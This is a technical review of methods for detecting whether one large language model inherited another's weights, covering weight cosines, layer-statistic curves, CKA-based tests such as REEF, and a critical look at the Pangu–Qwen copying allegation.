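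However, gains can't explain the two highest values, 0.089 and 0.158, and their cause is unclear. When Thakur and Khoury reordered only the MLP units of derived models, the cosine fell by more than 93%, so their score must come almost entirely from MLP weights, which contain no gains. An examiner should compare a raw cosine with those of real unrelated models of the same design, scored in the same way, rather than with the value for random vectors.

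A cosine near 1 across the large matrices is strong evidence of shared weights, since no known pair of independently trained large models comes close to it. The sharing may still be innocent if the developer had permission to use the base model or if both models descend from a common ancestor. In models that handle images, the match may also come from a published image encoder that both developers used, so the language layers need a separate comparison. The score doesn't show how one model was made from the other. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool misclassified Nous-Hermes, a fine-tuned model, as a quantized copy because fine-tuning had changed its weights so little.

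A low cosine is harder to interpret. HuRef argues that a model cannot move far from its base without losing its abilities. To test this, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with an added penalty on its cosine with the original. As the cosine dropped, the model's benchmark scores fell quickly toward random guessing. But the penalty pushed the weights away from the base whether or not the change helped the model. Long training on useful data can move a model much further without ruining it, as with Code Llama, whose cosine with Llama 2 is only 0.686.

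PCS does much worse on the 150 pairs that Zeng and colleagues assembled for AWM. Its AUROC is 0.860, and it finds only 43% of the derived models at a 1% false positive rate. There are ten derived models for each kind of change:

| Change to the base model | AUROC | Found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.984 | 90% |
| Continued pretraining | 0.959 | 60% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.958 | 50% |
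| Adding images, audio or video | 0.802 | 50% |
| Upcycling | 0.791 | 0% |
| Pruning | 0.666 | 10% |

The poor results for pruning and upcycling are unsurprising, because both change the shapes or number of the tensors, which leaves no obvious way to match up the weights. *AttnDiff* first restores or cuts tensors to matching shapes, so the score depends partly on how it does this. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) also says that direct weight comparison is likely to be weak after structural changes or large updates.

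The result for ordinary fine-tuning is odd, given that the fine-tuned models in HuRef all scored above 0.995. The calculation may have misaligned the weights. Fine-tuning often adds a few tokens to the vocabulary, and each one adds a row to the embedding matrix. If that matrix comes first when the weights are flattened into one vector, one extra row shifts every later weight in Llama 2 7B by 4,096 places, and the cosine then compares unrelated weights.

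Comparing each tensor separately, and comparing embedding rows only for shared tokens, avoids this problem. In Thakur and Khoury's tests on small models with matching shapes, cosine similarity between raw weights perfectly separated related pairs from unrelated ones.

Routine conversion of a Llama-type model to GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, can lower the score because it reorders the rows of Q and K. Bin Adil and Aamir reverse this reordering before comparing. Someone can also deliberately reorder the hidden units, which removes most of the raw cosine without changing the model's outputs. A low score alone therefore cannot establish that two models are independent.

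## Comparing weight statistics layer by layer

Another method, coarser than the raw cosine, reduces each weight matrix to a single number, such as the standard deviation of its entries, and compares how that number changes layer by layer in each model. The resulting curves are quick to compute and work for models of different shapes, but they summarize billions of weights in only a few dozen or a few hundred numbers, and unrelated models often have similar curves.

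### Standard-deviation curves

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* compares two models in four steps:

1. Compute the standard deviation of all the entries in each layer's Q matrix, which gives one sequence per model. Do the same for K, V and O.
2. Rescale each sequence to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. If one model has fewer layers, stretch its sequences to the length of the other's by linear interpolation.
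4. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the two models' sequences for each type of matrix, and average the four results.

The second step makes the curves easier to plot together but does not affect the score, because Pearson correlation ignores the mean and the scale. The paper leaves out the MLPs because upcycling can alter them directly. It also leaves out the normalization gains and biases because they are easy to change. According to the paper, the method may not work for models with fewer than a billion parameters.

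The table shows made-up standard deviations, multiplied by 1,000, for three five-layer models.

| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Correlation with base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20 | 24 | 27 | 29 | 30 | |
| Derived | 21 | 25.1 | 28 | 30.1 | 31 | 0.9999 |
| Independent | 11 | 13 | 17 | 18 | 21 | 0.969 |

For the independent model, subtracting the means (26 and 16) leaves (−6, −2, 1, 3, 4) and (−5, −3, 1, 2, 5). The products of matching entries sum to 63, and the squares sum to 66 for the first list and 64 for the second, so the correlation is 63/√(66 × 64) = 0.969.

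This score is high only because both curves rise with depth. From one layer to the next, the base model's values rise by 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the independent model's by 2, 4, 1 and 3. The correlation between these two sets of steps is exactly 0, while the correlation between the derived model's steps and the base model's is 0.997. Comparing the steps is therefore a useful extra check, although heavy retraining could weaken the correlation in a true descendant.

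Interpolation can make chance matches more likely because it smooths the curve. Stretching a four-layer model's values of 12, 16, 18 and 22 to five layers gives 12, 15, 17, 19 and 22, which have a correlation of 0.970 with the base. The three middle values are averages of neighbouring values in the original.

For a model with 48 layers, such as Qwen2.5-14B, the textbook formula gives a correlation of 0.927 a p-value below 10⁻²⁰. But the formula assumes that the layers' values are independent, and neighbouring layers of a trained model tend to have similar values.

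### The Pangu measurement

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* applied the method to twelve models, including Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, a dense model. The correlations between these two were 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, with a mean of 0.927. Most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The paper concludes that Huawei upcycled Qwen2.5-14B into Pangu Pro MoE. It describes such a match between independent models as extremely unlikely, but doesn't calculate the probability.

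Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab also acknowledged that it had drawn on other open-source code (Zhang, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, 2025).

The paper shows that real descendants keep their base model's curves. Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, a fine-tune, is almost indistinguishable from its base, and Qwen1.5-MoE still resembles Qwen-1.8B after upcycling. The weak point is the comparison with unrelated models. Pairs within the Qwen family scored between 0.4 and 0.9, although many of these are models of different sizes that presumably share no weights. A score of 0.927 is only slightly above the top of that range.

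Chen and colleagues later ran the same method on 27 pairs of models from different developers. Five of these unrelated pairs scored above 0.927, including Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B (0.956), Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B (0.952), and Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B (0.931). More than half of the 27 scored above 0.7, which doesn't fit the stated background of 0.3 to 0.7. The choice of models might explain the difference, or the two papers may use different calculations for the score. If the calculations match, nearly one in five of these unrelated pairs looks at least as similar as Pangu and Qwen.

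The 150-pair test by Zeng and colleagues gives similar results. The standard-deviation method has an AUROC of 0.957, but finds only 75% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate. It finds every model that was fine-tuned, trained with reinforcement learning or extended to images and audio, but 80% of upcycled models, 40% of pruned models and only 30% of those with long continued pretraining. Scores for unrelated pairs also vary so much that the average fine-tuned model, which scores close to 1, is only about 1.5 standard deviations above the average unrelated pair.

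These results matter for Pangu because its alleged descent involves both upcycling and very long retraining. Huawei's technical report puts the training at 13 trillion tokens. If the allegation is true, Pangu is the kind of descendant that is hardest to distinguish from an unrelated model with this method.

### Spectral trace

Chen and colleagues propose a score of their own, Trace, to separate three groups: independent models, models from the same series, and models that share a base. For a weight matrix W with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, they compute

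t(W) = √(tr(WᵀW)) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

This also equals the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W. The remaining steps are the same as before: building a curve over the layers, interpolating if necessary and taking the Pearson correlation. Trace averages the correlations over all seven matrices of the block.

Trace is similar to the standard-deviation method. If the entries of an m × n matrix average about zero, t(W) is √(mn) times their standard deviation. The factor √(mn) is normally the same in every layer of a model, and constant factors don't affect Pearson correlation. The two methods should therefore give almost the same result for Q, K, V and O, and differ mainly because Trace also includes the three MLP matrices.

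The MLPs appear to make a large difference. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B score 0.931 on standard deviations but only 0.226 on Trace. Both figures can be right only if the two models' MLP curves have an average correlation of about −0.7. This suggests that the MLP curves, which received little attention, may be the strongest part of the Pangu evidence. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* also plots these curves for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, and they look very similar for all three matrices. However, it gives no correlations for them, and its only point of comparison is a pair of Qwen models.

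| Relation in Chen and colleagues' test | Pairs | Lowest Trace score | Highest Trace score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 27 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| Same series | 10 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Shared base | 20 | 0.997 | 1.000 |

The average score is 0.311 for independent pairs and 0.650 for same-series pairs. Pairs of one Qwen2.5 and one Qwen3 model, which have the same developer but different designs and training data, average 0.479. Trace separates same-series pairs from shared-base pairs perfectly. Its AUROC for telling independent pairs from same-series pairs is 0.850, compared with 0.655 for the standard-deviation method.

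The 0.850 is probably wrong. Chen and colleagues doubled their 57 pairs to 114 by adding slight random noise to copies of the models. Noise this weak should barely change the scores, yet the Trace score falls from 0.617 to 0.029 for Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, and from 0.868 to 0.426 for Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. The standard-deviation scores of both pairs stay the same, so a calculation error is more likely than a real effect. The scores listed for the original pairs alone give an AUROC of about 0.96 for Trace and 0.67 for the standard-deviation method.

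Neither figure measures how well Trace detects descent, because same-series models share no weights. Detecting descent depends on the gap between 0.93 and 0.997, which may not be real. All 20 shared-base pairs involve ordinary post-training, such as instruction tuning, and none involves long continued pretraining. Chen and colleagues also count Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B as a same-series pair, whereas Zeng and colleagues list a fine-tune of Mixtral as an upcycled descendant of Mistral 7B. Zeng and colleagues' method, which compares aligned weights, gives this pair 0.67 and every other same-series pair less than 0.09, so Mixtral probably inherits weights from Mistral. If so, no threshold would classify every pair correctly, because a true descendant has a Trace score of 0.868, while Pythia 1.4B and Pythia 2.8B score 0.930 without sharing any weights.

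Trace also can't show how much further training a descendant has had, since nearly all light modifications score close to 1. Chen and colleagues use a second score for this, based on the angles between the leading singular directions of matching matrices. Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.976 after fine-tuning on 5,200 instruction examples and 0.889 after fine-tuning on 52,000. But just storing Qwen2.5-7B at 4-bit precision lowers the score to 0.357, so a low score doesn't always mean heavy training.

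### Heavy-tailed spectral signatures

Trace and the standard deviation both measure the overall size of a matrix. Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, measure the shape of its spectrum instead. They take the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squared singular values of W. In trained networks, some of these are far larger than the rest, and the number of eigenvalues near a large value λ falls off roughly as λ^(−α). A small exponent α means a heavy tail, with more very large eigenvalues. The Hill estimator calculates α from the k largest eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₖ, and the next one down, λₖ₊₁:

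α = 1 + k / [ln(λ₁/λₖ₊₁) + … + ln(λₖ/λₖ₊₁)]

Zhang and colleagues set k to half the number of eigenvalues. For example, if the three largest eigenvalues are 8, 4 and 2 and the next is 1, the logarithms of their ratios to the next eigenvalue add up to ln 64 = 4.16, and α = 1 + 3/4.16 = 1.72. Multiplying a layer's weight matrix by a constant changes its standard deviation but not α, because these ratios stay the same. Reordering or rotating the rows and columns doesn't change α either.

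The signature consists of α for each of the seven matrices in every layer. To compare two models, Zhang and colleagues rank each model's layers by α for each type of matrix, correlate the two rankings, and average the seven correlations. Ranking doesn't remove the problem with smooth curves. In the five-layer example above, the independent model's values rise at every layer, as the base's do, so its rank correlation with the base would be 1.

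In the main test, the signature identified the correct base for 126 of 128 derived models (98.44%) from eight candidates. This is good evidence that it can pick the right base from a list. The test doesn't measure how often the signature would link an unrelated model to a base, because every model tested descended from one of the eight.

Other results in the paper show that the scores of related and unrelated models overlap. The first LLaMA-7B scores 0.92 against Llama 2 7B, although the two are independent. Other unrelated models score between 0.60 and 0.77. Fine-tunes of Llama 2 score at least 0.97, but a copy with half its weights set to zero scores 0.89, and a merged Japanese model scores only 0.80 to 0.87 against its parents.

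To compare models of different depths, Zhang and colleagues match the layers in order, skipping some layers of the deeper model to get the closest fit. Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta pruned from Llama 3.1 8B, scores 0.89 against the larger model. The unrelated Qwen2.5-7B still scores 0.77, probably in part because the procedure selects the most favourable match. The skipped layers may be more informative than the score. In the Llama comparison, they are layers 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the 8B model, which is consistent with an earlier match that Zhu and colleagues based on the models' activations.

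Zhang and colleagues also tested Pangu, averaging α over the experts in each layer:

| Model compared with Pangu Pro MoE | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.91 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-14B | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.84 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.30 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.07 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.04 |

The top three are Qwen2.5-14B and two models derived from it. This result supports the original allegation because a different team obtained it from a different property of the weights, and it includes the MLPs. However, the paper assumes that Pangu descends from Qwen, compares Pangu with only three models outside the Qwen2.5 line, and reports a higher score, 0.92, for the two independent Llama models.

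No one appears to have published a comparison of Pangu and Qwen using a more decisive method. Zeng and colleagues did not test Pangu, although their method recognized every upcycled model in their sample and also recognized Qwen2.5-Coder after 5.5 trillion tokens of further training. Huawei released Pangu's weights in June 2025, so anyone could compare its attention matrices with Qwen's directly.

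### Shared recipe or shared weights

Even a perfect match between two curves would not rule out that the models were trained separately from different random starting weights. A matrix with 16.8 million entries has almost the same standard deviation whichever random numbers it starts from. Two separate draws with the same settings typically differ by about 0.02%, so the starting weights barely affect the curve. The same seems to be true of α. Zhang and colleagues found that α is nearly uniform across layers before training, and that its curve settles after about 16,000 training steps.

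The shape of a curve must therefore come mostly from the training recipe, meaning the design, data and optimizer settings. Two runs of one recipe from different random starts would probably have very similar curves, even though they are independent by definition. None of the papers on these curves reports testing this. The Pythia runs with several seeds would allow such a test, but those models are all below the billion parameters at which *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* describes its method as reliable.

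A high correlation can therefore mean a shared base or just a similar recipe, so it is most useful for choosing which base models to examine more closely. A low correlation is good evidence against light fine-tuning, since known fine-tunes score close to 1, but it doesn't rule out descent followed by pruning or heavy retraining. Bin Adil and Aamir use standard-deviation curves as only one of four signals, and their tool labels even a strong overall match "statistically consistent" with derivation. Establishing that one model inherited another's weights requires evidence that depends on the individual weights or on the order of the units.

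## Comparing internal activations

Activations are the vectors a model computes while producing an answer. They preserve far more detail than a curve of standard deviations, and an examiner can compare them even when two models differ in width or depth. But they reflect what a model has learned, so two models with no shared weights can have similar activations.

The examiner runs the same texts through both models and records the residual stream after a chosen block. The models' tokenizers may split a text differently, so it is simplest to keep one vector per text, such as the one at the last token. With m texts, this gives an m × p matrix X for one model and an m × q matrix Y for the other, where row i of each matrix comes from text i. The examiner then subtracts each column's mean from its entries.

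Reordering the hidden units inside an MLP doesn't change these matrices, because the MLP's output stays the same. Reordering the dimensions of the residual stream only reorders the columns, so it doesn't affect a score that ignores column order.

### SVCCA

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, introduced singular vector canonical correlation analysis, which has three steps:

1. Apply a singular value decomposition to X and to Y, and keep only the directions with the most variance, usually enough to explain 99% of it.
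2. Find the combination of X's directions and the combination of Y's directions that correlate most strongly across the m texts. Repeat for further combinations that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
3. Average the resulting correlations ρ₁ to ρₖ.

The second step, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), gives the same result after any invertible linear change to the activations, including rotation and unequal stretching. SVCCA as a whole is slightly less invariant, because unequal stretching can change which directions the first step keeps.

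This flexibility makes chance agreement a serious problem when there are few texts. With 200 centred texts, activations can span at most 199 dimensions, and a model with 4,096 coordinates can fill them all. CCA alone would then give any two such models a perfect score. If SVCCA keeps k directions from each of two unrelated models, their average squared correlation over m texts is still about k/(m − 1), or 0.25 for 50 directions and 200 texts.

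### Linear CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment, or CKA, as an alternative. Its linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. There is a more intuitive way to read this formula. The matrix XXᵀ lists the dot product between one model's vectors for every pair of texts, and YYᵀ does the same for the other model. CKA is the cosine similarity between these two lists, so it is high when both models treat the same pairs of texts as alike.

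For example, suppose model A has two units, model B has one, and both read four texts:

| Text | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Here XᵀY has entries 4 and 0, so the numerator is 16. XᵀX has 4 in both diagonal entries and 0 in the others, so its norm is √32, and YᵀY is 4. CKA is 16/(√32 × 4) ≈ 0.71.

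Swapping A's units, rotating its activations or doubling all of them leaves the CKA score at 0.71, but tripling only unit 1 raises it to 0.99. The canonical correlation is 1 before and after this change, because A's unit 1 matches B's exactly. The CKA score rises because CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, whereas SVCCA gives equal weight to every direction it keeps.

### Bias in small samples

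Linear CKA is too high when there are few texts. The diagonal entries of XXᵀ and YYᵀ compare each text with itself, so they are positive in every model and add to the score even if nothing else agrees. For two independent random matrices with p columns each, the expected score is approximately

p / (p + m)

With 4,096 columns and 200 texts, the score expected by chance is 0.95, and with 10,000 texts it is still 0.29. The bias is much smaller for real activations because they vary mostly along a few directions, and the effective number of these directions takes the place of the number of columns. With 50 effective directions and 200 texts, two unrelated models would score 0.2 by chance.

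The unbiased version replaces each of the three quantities in the formula with a corrected estimate. Let K and L be XXᵀ and YYᵀ with their diagonals set to zero, and let **1** be a column of m ones. Then

H(K, L) = [tr(KL) + (**1**ᵀK**1**)(**1**ᵀL**1**)/((m − 1)(m − 2)) − 2(**1**ᵀKL**1**)/(m − 2)] / (m(m − 3))

unbiased CKA = H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L))

This score can be negative, and its values for unrelated random data centre on zero. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) uses the zero-diagonal estimator on small batches. Zeng and colleagues apply unbiased CKA to weights instead of activations. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) addresses the same bias, including in brain recordings.

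The correction removes only chance agreement. If two separately trained models really do represent texts in similar ways, unbiased CKA will also be high.

### Why a high score does not prove ancestry

Kornblith and colleagues wanted a measure that could match layers across networks. They trained networks with the same architecture from different random starts and checked whether each layer was most similar to the corresponding layer of another network. According to Nguyen and colleagues, linear CKA reliably matched the corresponding layers, and several other measures did not. CKA passed this test because it detected similarity between networks that share no weights, but an ancestry test must give such pairs a low score.

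CKA scores can also be misleading. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari et al., 2022) showed that CKA is sensitive to outliers and can change substantially while a network's behaviour barely changes. If one text out of 200 produces a far longer vector than the others in both models, that text accounts for nearly all of both similarity lists, and CKA approaches 1 regardless of the vectors for the other 199 texts. An examiner can check for this by removing the texts with the longest vectors and recomputing the score.

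Versions of CKA also differ in how many inputs they need to give a stable score. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions needed about 10,000 images in tests on vision models, while one that focuses on close neighbours needed 30,000.

### REEF and its original results

In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used linear CKA to test whether one language model descends from another. They ran 200 questions and answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, through Llama 2 7B and various other models. At layer 18, which they used for most experiments, the average CKA score was 0.997 for derived models and 0.222 for unrelated models.

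Heavily modified models still scored high. Llemma scored 0.996, and several pruned models with 1.3 or 2.7 billion parameters scored at least 0.928. The paper reports low scores for OpenLLaMA and Amber, which other teams trained from scratch using the Llama design.

Scores for unrelated models started higher and fell below 0.2 as the number of texts grew, as the bias in CKA would produce. Zhang and colleagues recommend 200 to 300 texts because most scores had settled by then. The gap between scores for related and unrelated models also depended on the texts used. It was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA but only 0.5 on ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements.

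Some of the comparisons with other methods are doubtful. Zhang and colleagues report a raw weight cosine of only 0.025 for WizardMath and 0.011 for Code Llama, both descendants of Llama 2. *AttnDiff* reports 0.997 and 0.530 for the same pairs. Added vocabulary rows can misalign the weights, which would explain the lower figures. REEF's apparent advantage over direct weight comparison may therefore come partly from a faulty baseline.

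The results on merged models also use a broader idea of ancestry than inherited weights. FuseLLM-7B learned from the outputs of Llama 2 7B, OpenLLaMA and MPT. Its raw weight cosine is 0.9997 with Llama 2, 0.019 with OpenLLaMA and zero with MPT, so it inherited weights only from Llama 2. The paper counts REEF scores of 0.67 with OpenLLaMA and 0.62 with MPT as successes, but they would be false positives as evidence of shared weights. Three scores for another model, FuseChat, match those of three pruned Llama models in the same table to four decimal places, probably because of a copying error.

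### The re-test on unrelated models

Zeng and colleagues applied REEF to ten independent 7B models and ten independent 13B models, comparing every pair within each group. On a scale of 0 to 100, the 45 pairs of 7B models averaged 42.47 and the 45 pairs of 13B models averaged 47.44. Of these 90 unrelated pairs, 17 scored above 80, the highest band in the original REEF paper, and some scored above 95.

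The first LLaMA-7B, Llama 2 7B and two versions of OpenLLaMA have the highest scores, all between 92.8 and 95.3 with one another. Architecture alone can't explain this, because Baichuan-7B and InternLM-7B have the same layer sizes as Llama 2 7B but score only 34 and 33 against it. Similar training data is a plausible cause, since separately trained models can learn similar representations from similar text.

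Over all 150 pairs, REEF's AUROC of 0.778 conceals large differences between kinds of descendants:

| Change to the base model | AUROC | Found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.000 | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.963 | 60% |
| Continued pretraining | 0.857 | 20% |
| Pruning | 0.692 | 0% |
| Adding images, audio or video | 0.648 | 0% |
| Upcycling | 0.508 | 0% |

REEF identifies fine-tuned models perfectly because they score even higher than OpenLLaMA, an unrelated model that scores 94.8 against the same base. It is much less reliable for models that have changed more from their base. Code Llama, for example, descends from that base but scores only about 82, which corresponds to the 1.31 standard deviations that Zeng and colleagues report between it and the average unrelated pair.

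The high score for OpenLLaMA also contradicts the original paper. In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) obtained 0.42 comparing OpenLLaMA with the chat version of Llama 2. Differences in the layer, texts or token position might explain the disagreement. An examiner should therefore judge a REEF score, like the raw cosine, against scores from models known to be unrelated, measured with the same settings.

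### Why results differ between test sets

Thakur and Khoury compared SVCCA and CKA on their small GPT-2-style models, all trained on the same children's stories. SVCCA reached an AUROC of 0.99 and CKA 0.86. On small MLPs, SVCCA reached 1.00 and CKA 0.83.

The GPT-2 test had 21 related pairs and 24 unrelated ones. The derived models had undergone a little further training, pruning or quantization. Of the unrelated pairs, 21 compared independent models and three compared a teacher with its distilled student. The models in every unrelated pair shared an architecture and data, which makes the test difficult for a method that measures what models have learned. SVCCA may do better because it gives equal weight to minor directions, which are more likely to differ between training runs. But the evidence is limited, because all 45 pairs involve just three base models and no comparable test of SVCCA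 covers large published models.

REEF has an AUROC of 0.987 in *AttnDiff*, compared with 0.778 in the test by Zeng and colleagues. *AttnDiff* compares 36 descendants of Llama 2 7B with 33 models from other families. None of those 33 scores above 0.5 with REEF, while 31 of the 90 unrelated pairs tested by Zeng and colleagues do. *AttnDiff* also leaves out upcycled models and models that handle images, on which REEF does little better than chance. Without those two groups, REEF's AUROC in the test by Zeng and colleagues would rise to 0.878.

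The remaining gap probably comes from the choice of unrelated models and differences in the measurements. *AttnDiff* lists the same REEF scores as the original paper, to four decimal places, for the fine-tuned and pruned models. It may have reused those figures, in which case it does not independently confirm them.

### Attention differences

*AttnDiff* also proposes a method that compares attention patterns instead of hidden states. It uses 60 pairs of prompts that differ by a single word, such as a statement that parallel lines never intersect and one that they always do. For each attention head, the method subtracts one prompt's attention map from the other's and keeps the three largest singular values of the difference. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every prompt pair produces 3,072 numbers. The method then stacks these into a 60-row matrix for each model and compares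 the two matrices using CKA.

Subtracting the maps raises Code Llama's score against Llama 2 from 0.51 to 0.99 and lowers the scores for unrelated models in the same experiment from about 0.4 to below 0.23. Using 15 or fewer pairs of prompts produces high scores for unrelated models.

On 36 descendants and 33 unrelated models, the method has an AUROC of 0.988, barely above REEF's 0.987. At a threshold of 0.25, it finds every descendant but also flags eight unrelated models. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes those false positives but reduces the number of descendants found to 28. The unrelated models come from other architectures and families, so the test shows little about how well the method handles independent models that closely resemble the base.

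*AttnDiff* also tests whether someone could train a model to hide its attention pattern. In a small experiment on one pair of Gemma 2 models, this training lowered the score on known prompts to 0.74, but the score on new prompts stayed at 0.99. An examiner should therefore keep the prompts private.

### Groups of co-active neurons

The FNF method borrows a technique from brain imaging. It runs ten passages from Wikipedia through each model and uses independent component analysis to find 64 groups of neurons in each that tend to be active together. It records each group's average activity at every token. It then pairs every group in one model with every group in the other, calculates the rank correlation between their activity for each passage, and averages the ten results for each pair. The score is the highest of these 4,096 averages.

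Liu and colleagues treat an FNF score above 0.5 as strong evidence of a common origin. Llemma scores 0.83 against the chat version of Llama 2, whereas OpenLLaMA scores 0.21 and Amber 0.30. Four pairs of models from different developers score at most 0.38. CKA does much worse on some of the same models, giving 0.91 to the unrelated ChatGLM2-6B and Llama 3 8B but only 0.32 to Mistral 7B and its descendant SOLAR-10.7B. FNF gives those pairs 0.32 and 0.57, respectively.

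The method is weakest on models from the same series. Qwen2.5-7B scores 0.58 against Qwen1.5-7B and 0.54 against Qwen2.5-3B. Liu and colleagues count these as correct detections of a family relationship, but the models presumably share no weights. Both scores are higher than the 0.50 for a copy of Llama 2 with half its parameters pruned, so in this small sample no threshold would separate true descendants from models that only share a training recipe.

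### Gradient statistics

Wu, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification*, propose a method called TensorGuard. It multiplies a weight matrix W by a random input x and calculates how the length of the output would change with each weight. The result is a gradient matrix

G = (Wx / ‖Wx‖) xᵀ

TensorGuard summarizes these gradients with 14 statistics, such as means and standard deviations, and adds the model's parameter count and number of layers to form a fingerprint. It then assigns each model to the group with the nearest fingerprint. In the main test, it matched 47 of 50 derived models to the correct base model out of eight.

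Most of this fingerprint reflects the model's design rather than its weights. Ten of its 16 numbers are norms, standard deviations or the two size counts. The vector Wx/‖Wx‖ always has length 1, so the norm of G equals the length of x whatever W contains. The standard deviation of G's entries then depends almost entirely on x and the shape of W. In the paper's example, Llama 3.2 1B, the embedding matrix has 128,256 rows, so a standard normal input should give a standard deviation of about 1/√128,256, or 0.0028, which is close to the reported 0.0029.

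Wu and colleagues attribute the three errors to extensive fine-tuning. One error involves a Gemma 3 derivative with "novision" in its name, and removing image layers would change the parameter count, which is part of the fingerprint. Like the main test of spectral signatures, this test includes no unrelated models, so it can't measure false positives. A separately trained model with the same layer sizes as its supposed base would probably have almost the same fingerprint.

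## How independently trained models come to resemble each other

Models with no shared weights can score high on many of the comparisons described so far. The usual innocent explanation is that their developers made similar choices, such as training on the same web text, using the same transformer design and picking similar optimizer settings. Anyone accused of copying can offer this explanation, so an examiner needs to know which similarities it can account for.

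### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their data and training objectives differ. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

For each input, their measure finds the k nearest neighbours in each model, meaning the k other inputs with the closest vectors. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common, from 0 to 1. Rotating a model's activations doesn't change the score. With captioned pictures, the measure can also compare a vision model given the pictures with a language model given the captions.

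Huh and colleagues grouped 78 vision models by their performance on a set of visual tasks and found that models in the better groups resembled each other more. Better language models also resembled vision models more, but the score, which is the average share of nearest neighbours that two models have in common, reached only 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is a strong match. With 1,024 captioned pictures and 10 neighbours per picture (k = 10), the settings in a later replication, chance would give a score of 10/1,023, or about 0.01. A score of 0.16 means the two models share 1.6 of 10 neighbours on average, which is far above chance but far from full agreement.

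The paper suggests a mechanism. Suppose a model learns a vector f for each event, so that dot products reflect how much more often two events occur together than chance would predict:

f(a) · f(b) ≈ log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

For two events that occur together four times as often as chance would predict, the logarithm is ln 4, or 1.39. If every event corresponds to exactly one image and one caption, these probabilities are the same for images and text, so both kinds of model learn the same dot products. Real captions leave out much of what a picture shows, a limit Huh and colleagues acknowledge. Two language models trained on much the same text come closer to meeting the condition. But rotating all of a model's vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so this mechanism doesn't determine which coordinates a model uses.

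### Replication and criticism

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reproduced the trend and found that part of it comes from how researchers measure similarity. The small-sample bias in CKA favours wider models. Deeper models also have an advantage because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which for two 32-layer models is the highest of 1,024 scores.

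To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model, so that its vectors no longer correspond to the other model's, and recompute the final score. Many shuffles show how high the score goes by chance. If 95% of chance scores fall below τ, a raw score s becomes

calibrated score = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

For example, a raw score of 0.50 with a τ of 0.40 becomes 0.17.

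They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly represent the same inputs as neighbours, but find little evidence that their representations share the same overall geometry.

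Like the unbiased version of CKA, this calibration removes only chance agreement, so a calibrated score above zero is not evidence of shared weights.

Other critics question what the convergence means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that researchers don't agree on what models are converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but rejects the Platonic interpretation, while *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the measured alignment may be spurious. An examiner doesn't need to settle this debate, but if independent models do agree more as they improve, methods that compare activations could produce more false positives.

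### Shared geometry of token embeddings

Similar training can also produce similar patterns in the weights. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, took the same 20,000 tokens from several models and computed the cosine between the embeddings of every pair of tokens within each model. They then correlated these cosines between models. This method works for models of different widths, and rotating a model's embeddings doesn't change the result.

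Most models in the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families had highly correlated tables, but the Gemma 2 models did not. The larger Llama 3 models have separate input and output matrices, and only their output matrices matched well. Lee and colleagues did not determine the reason.

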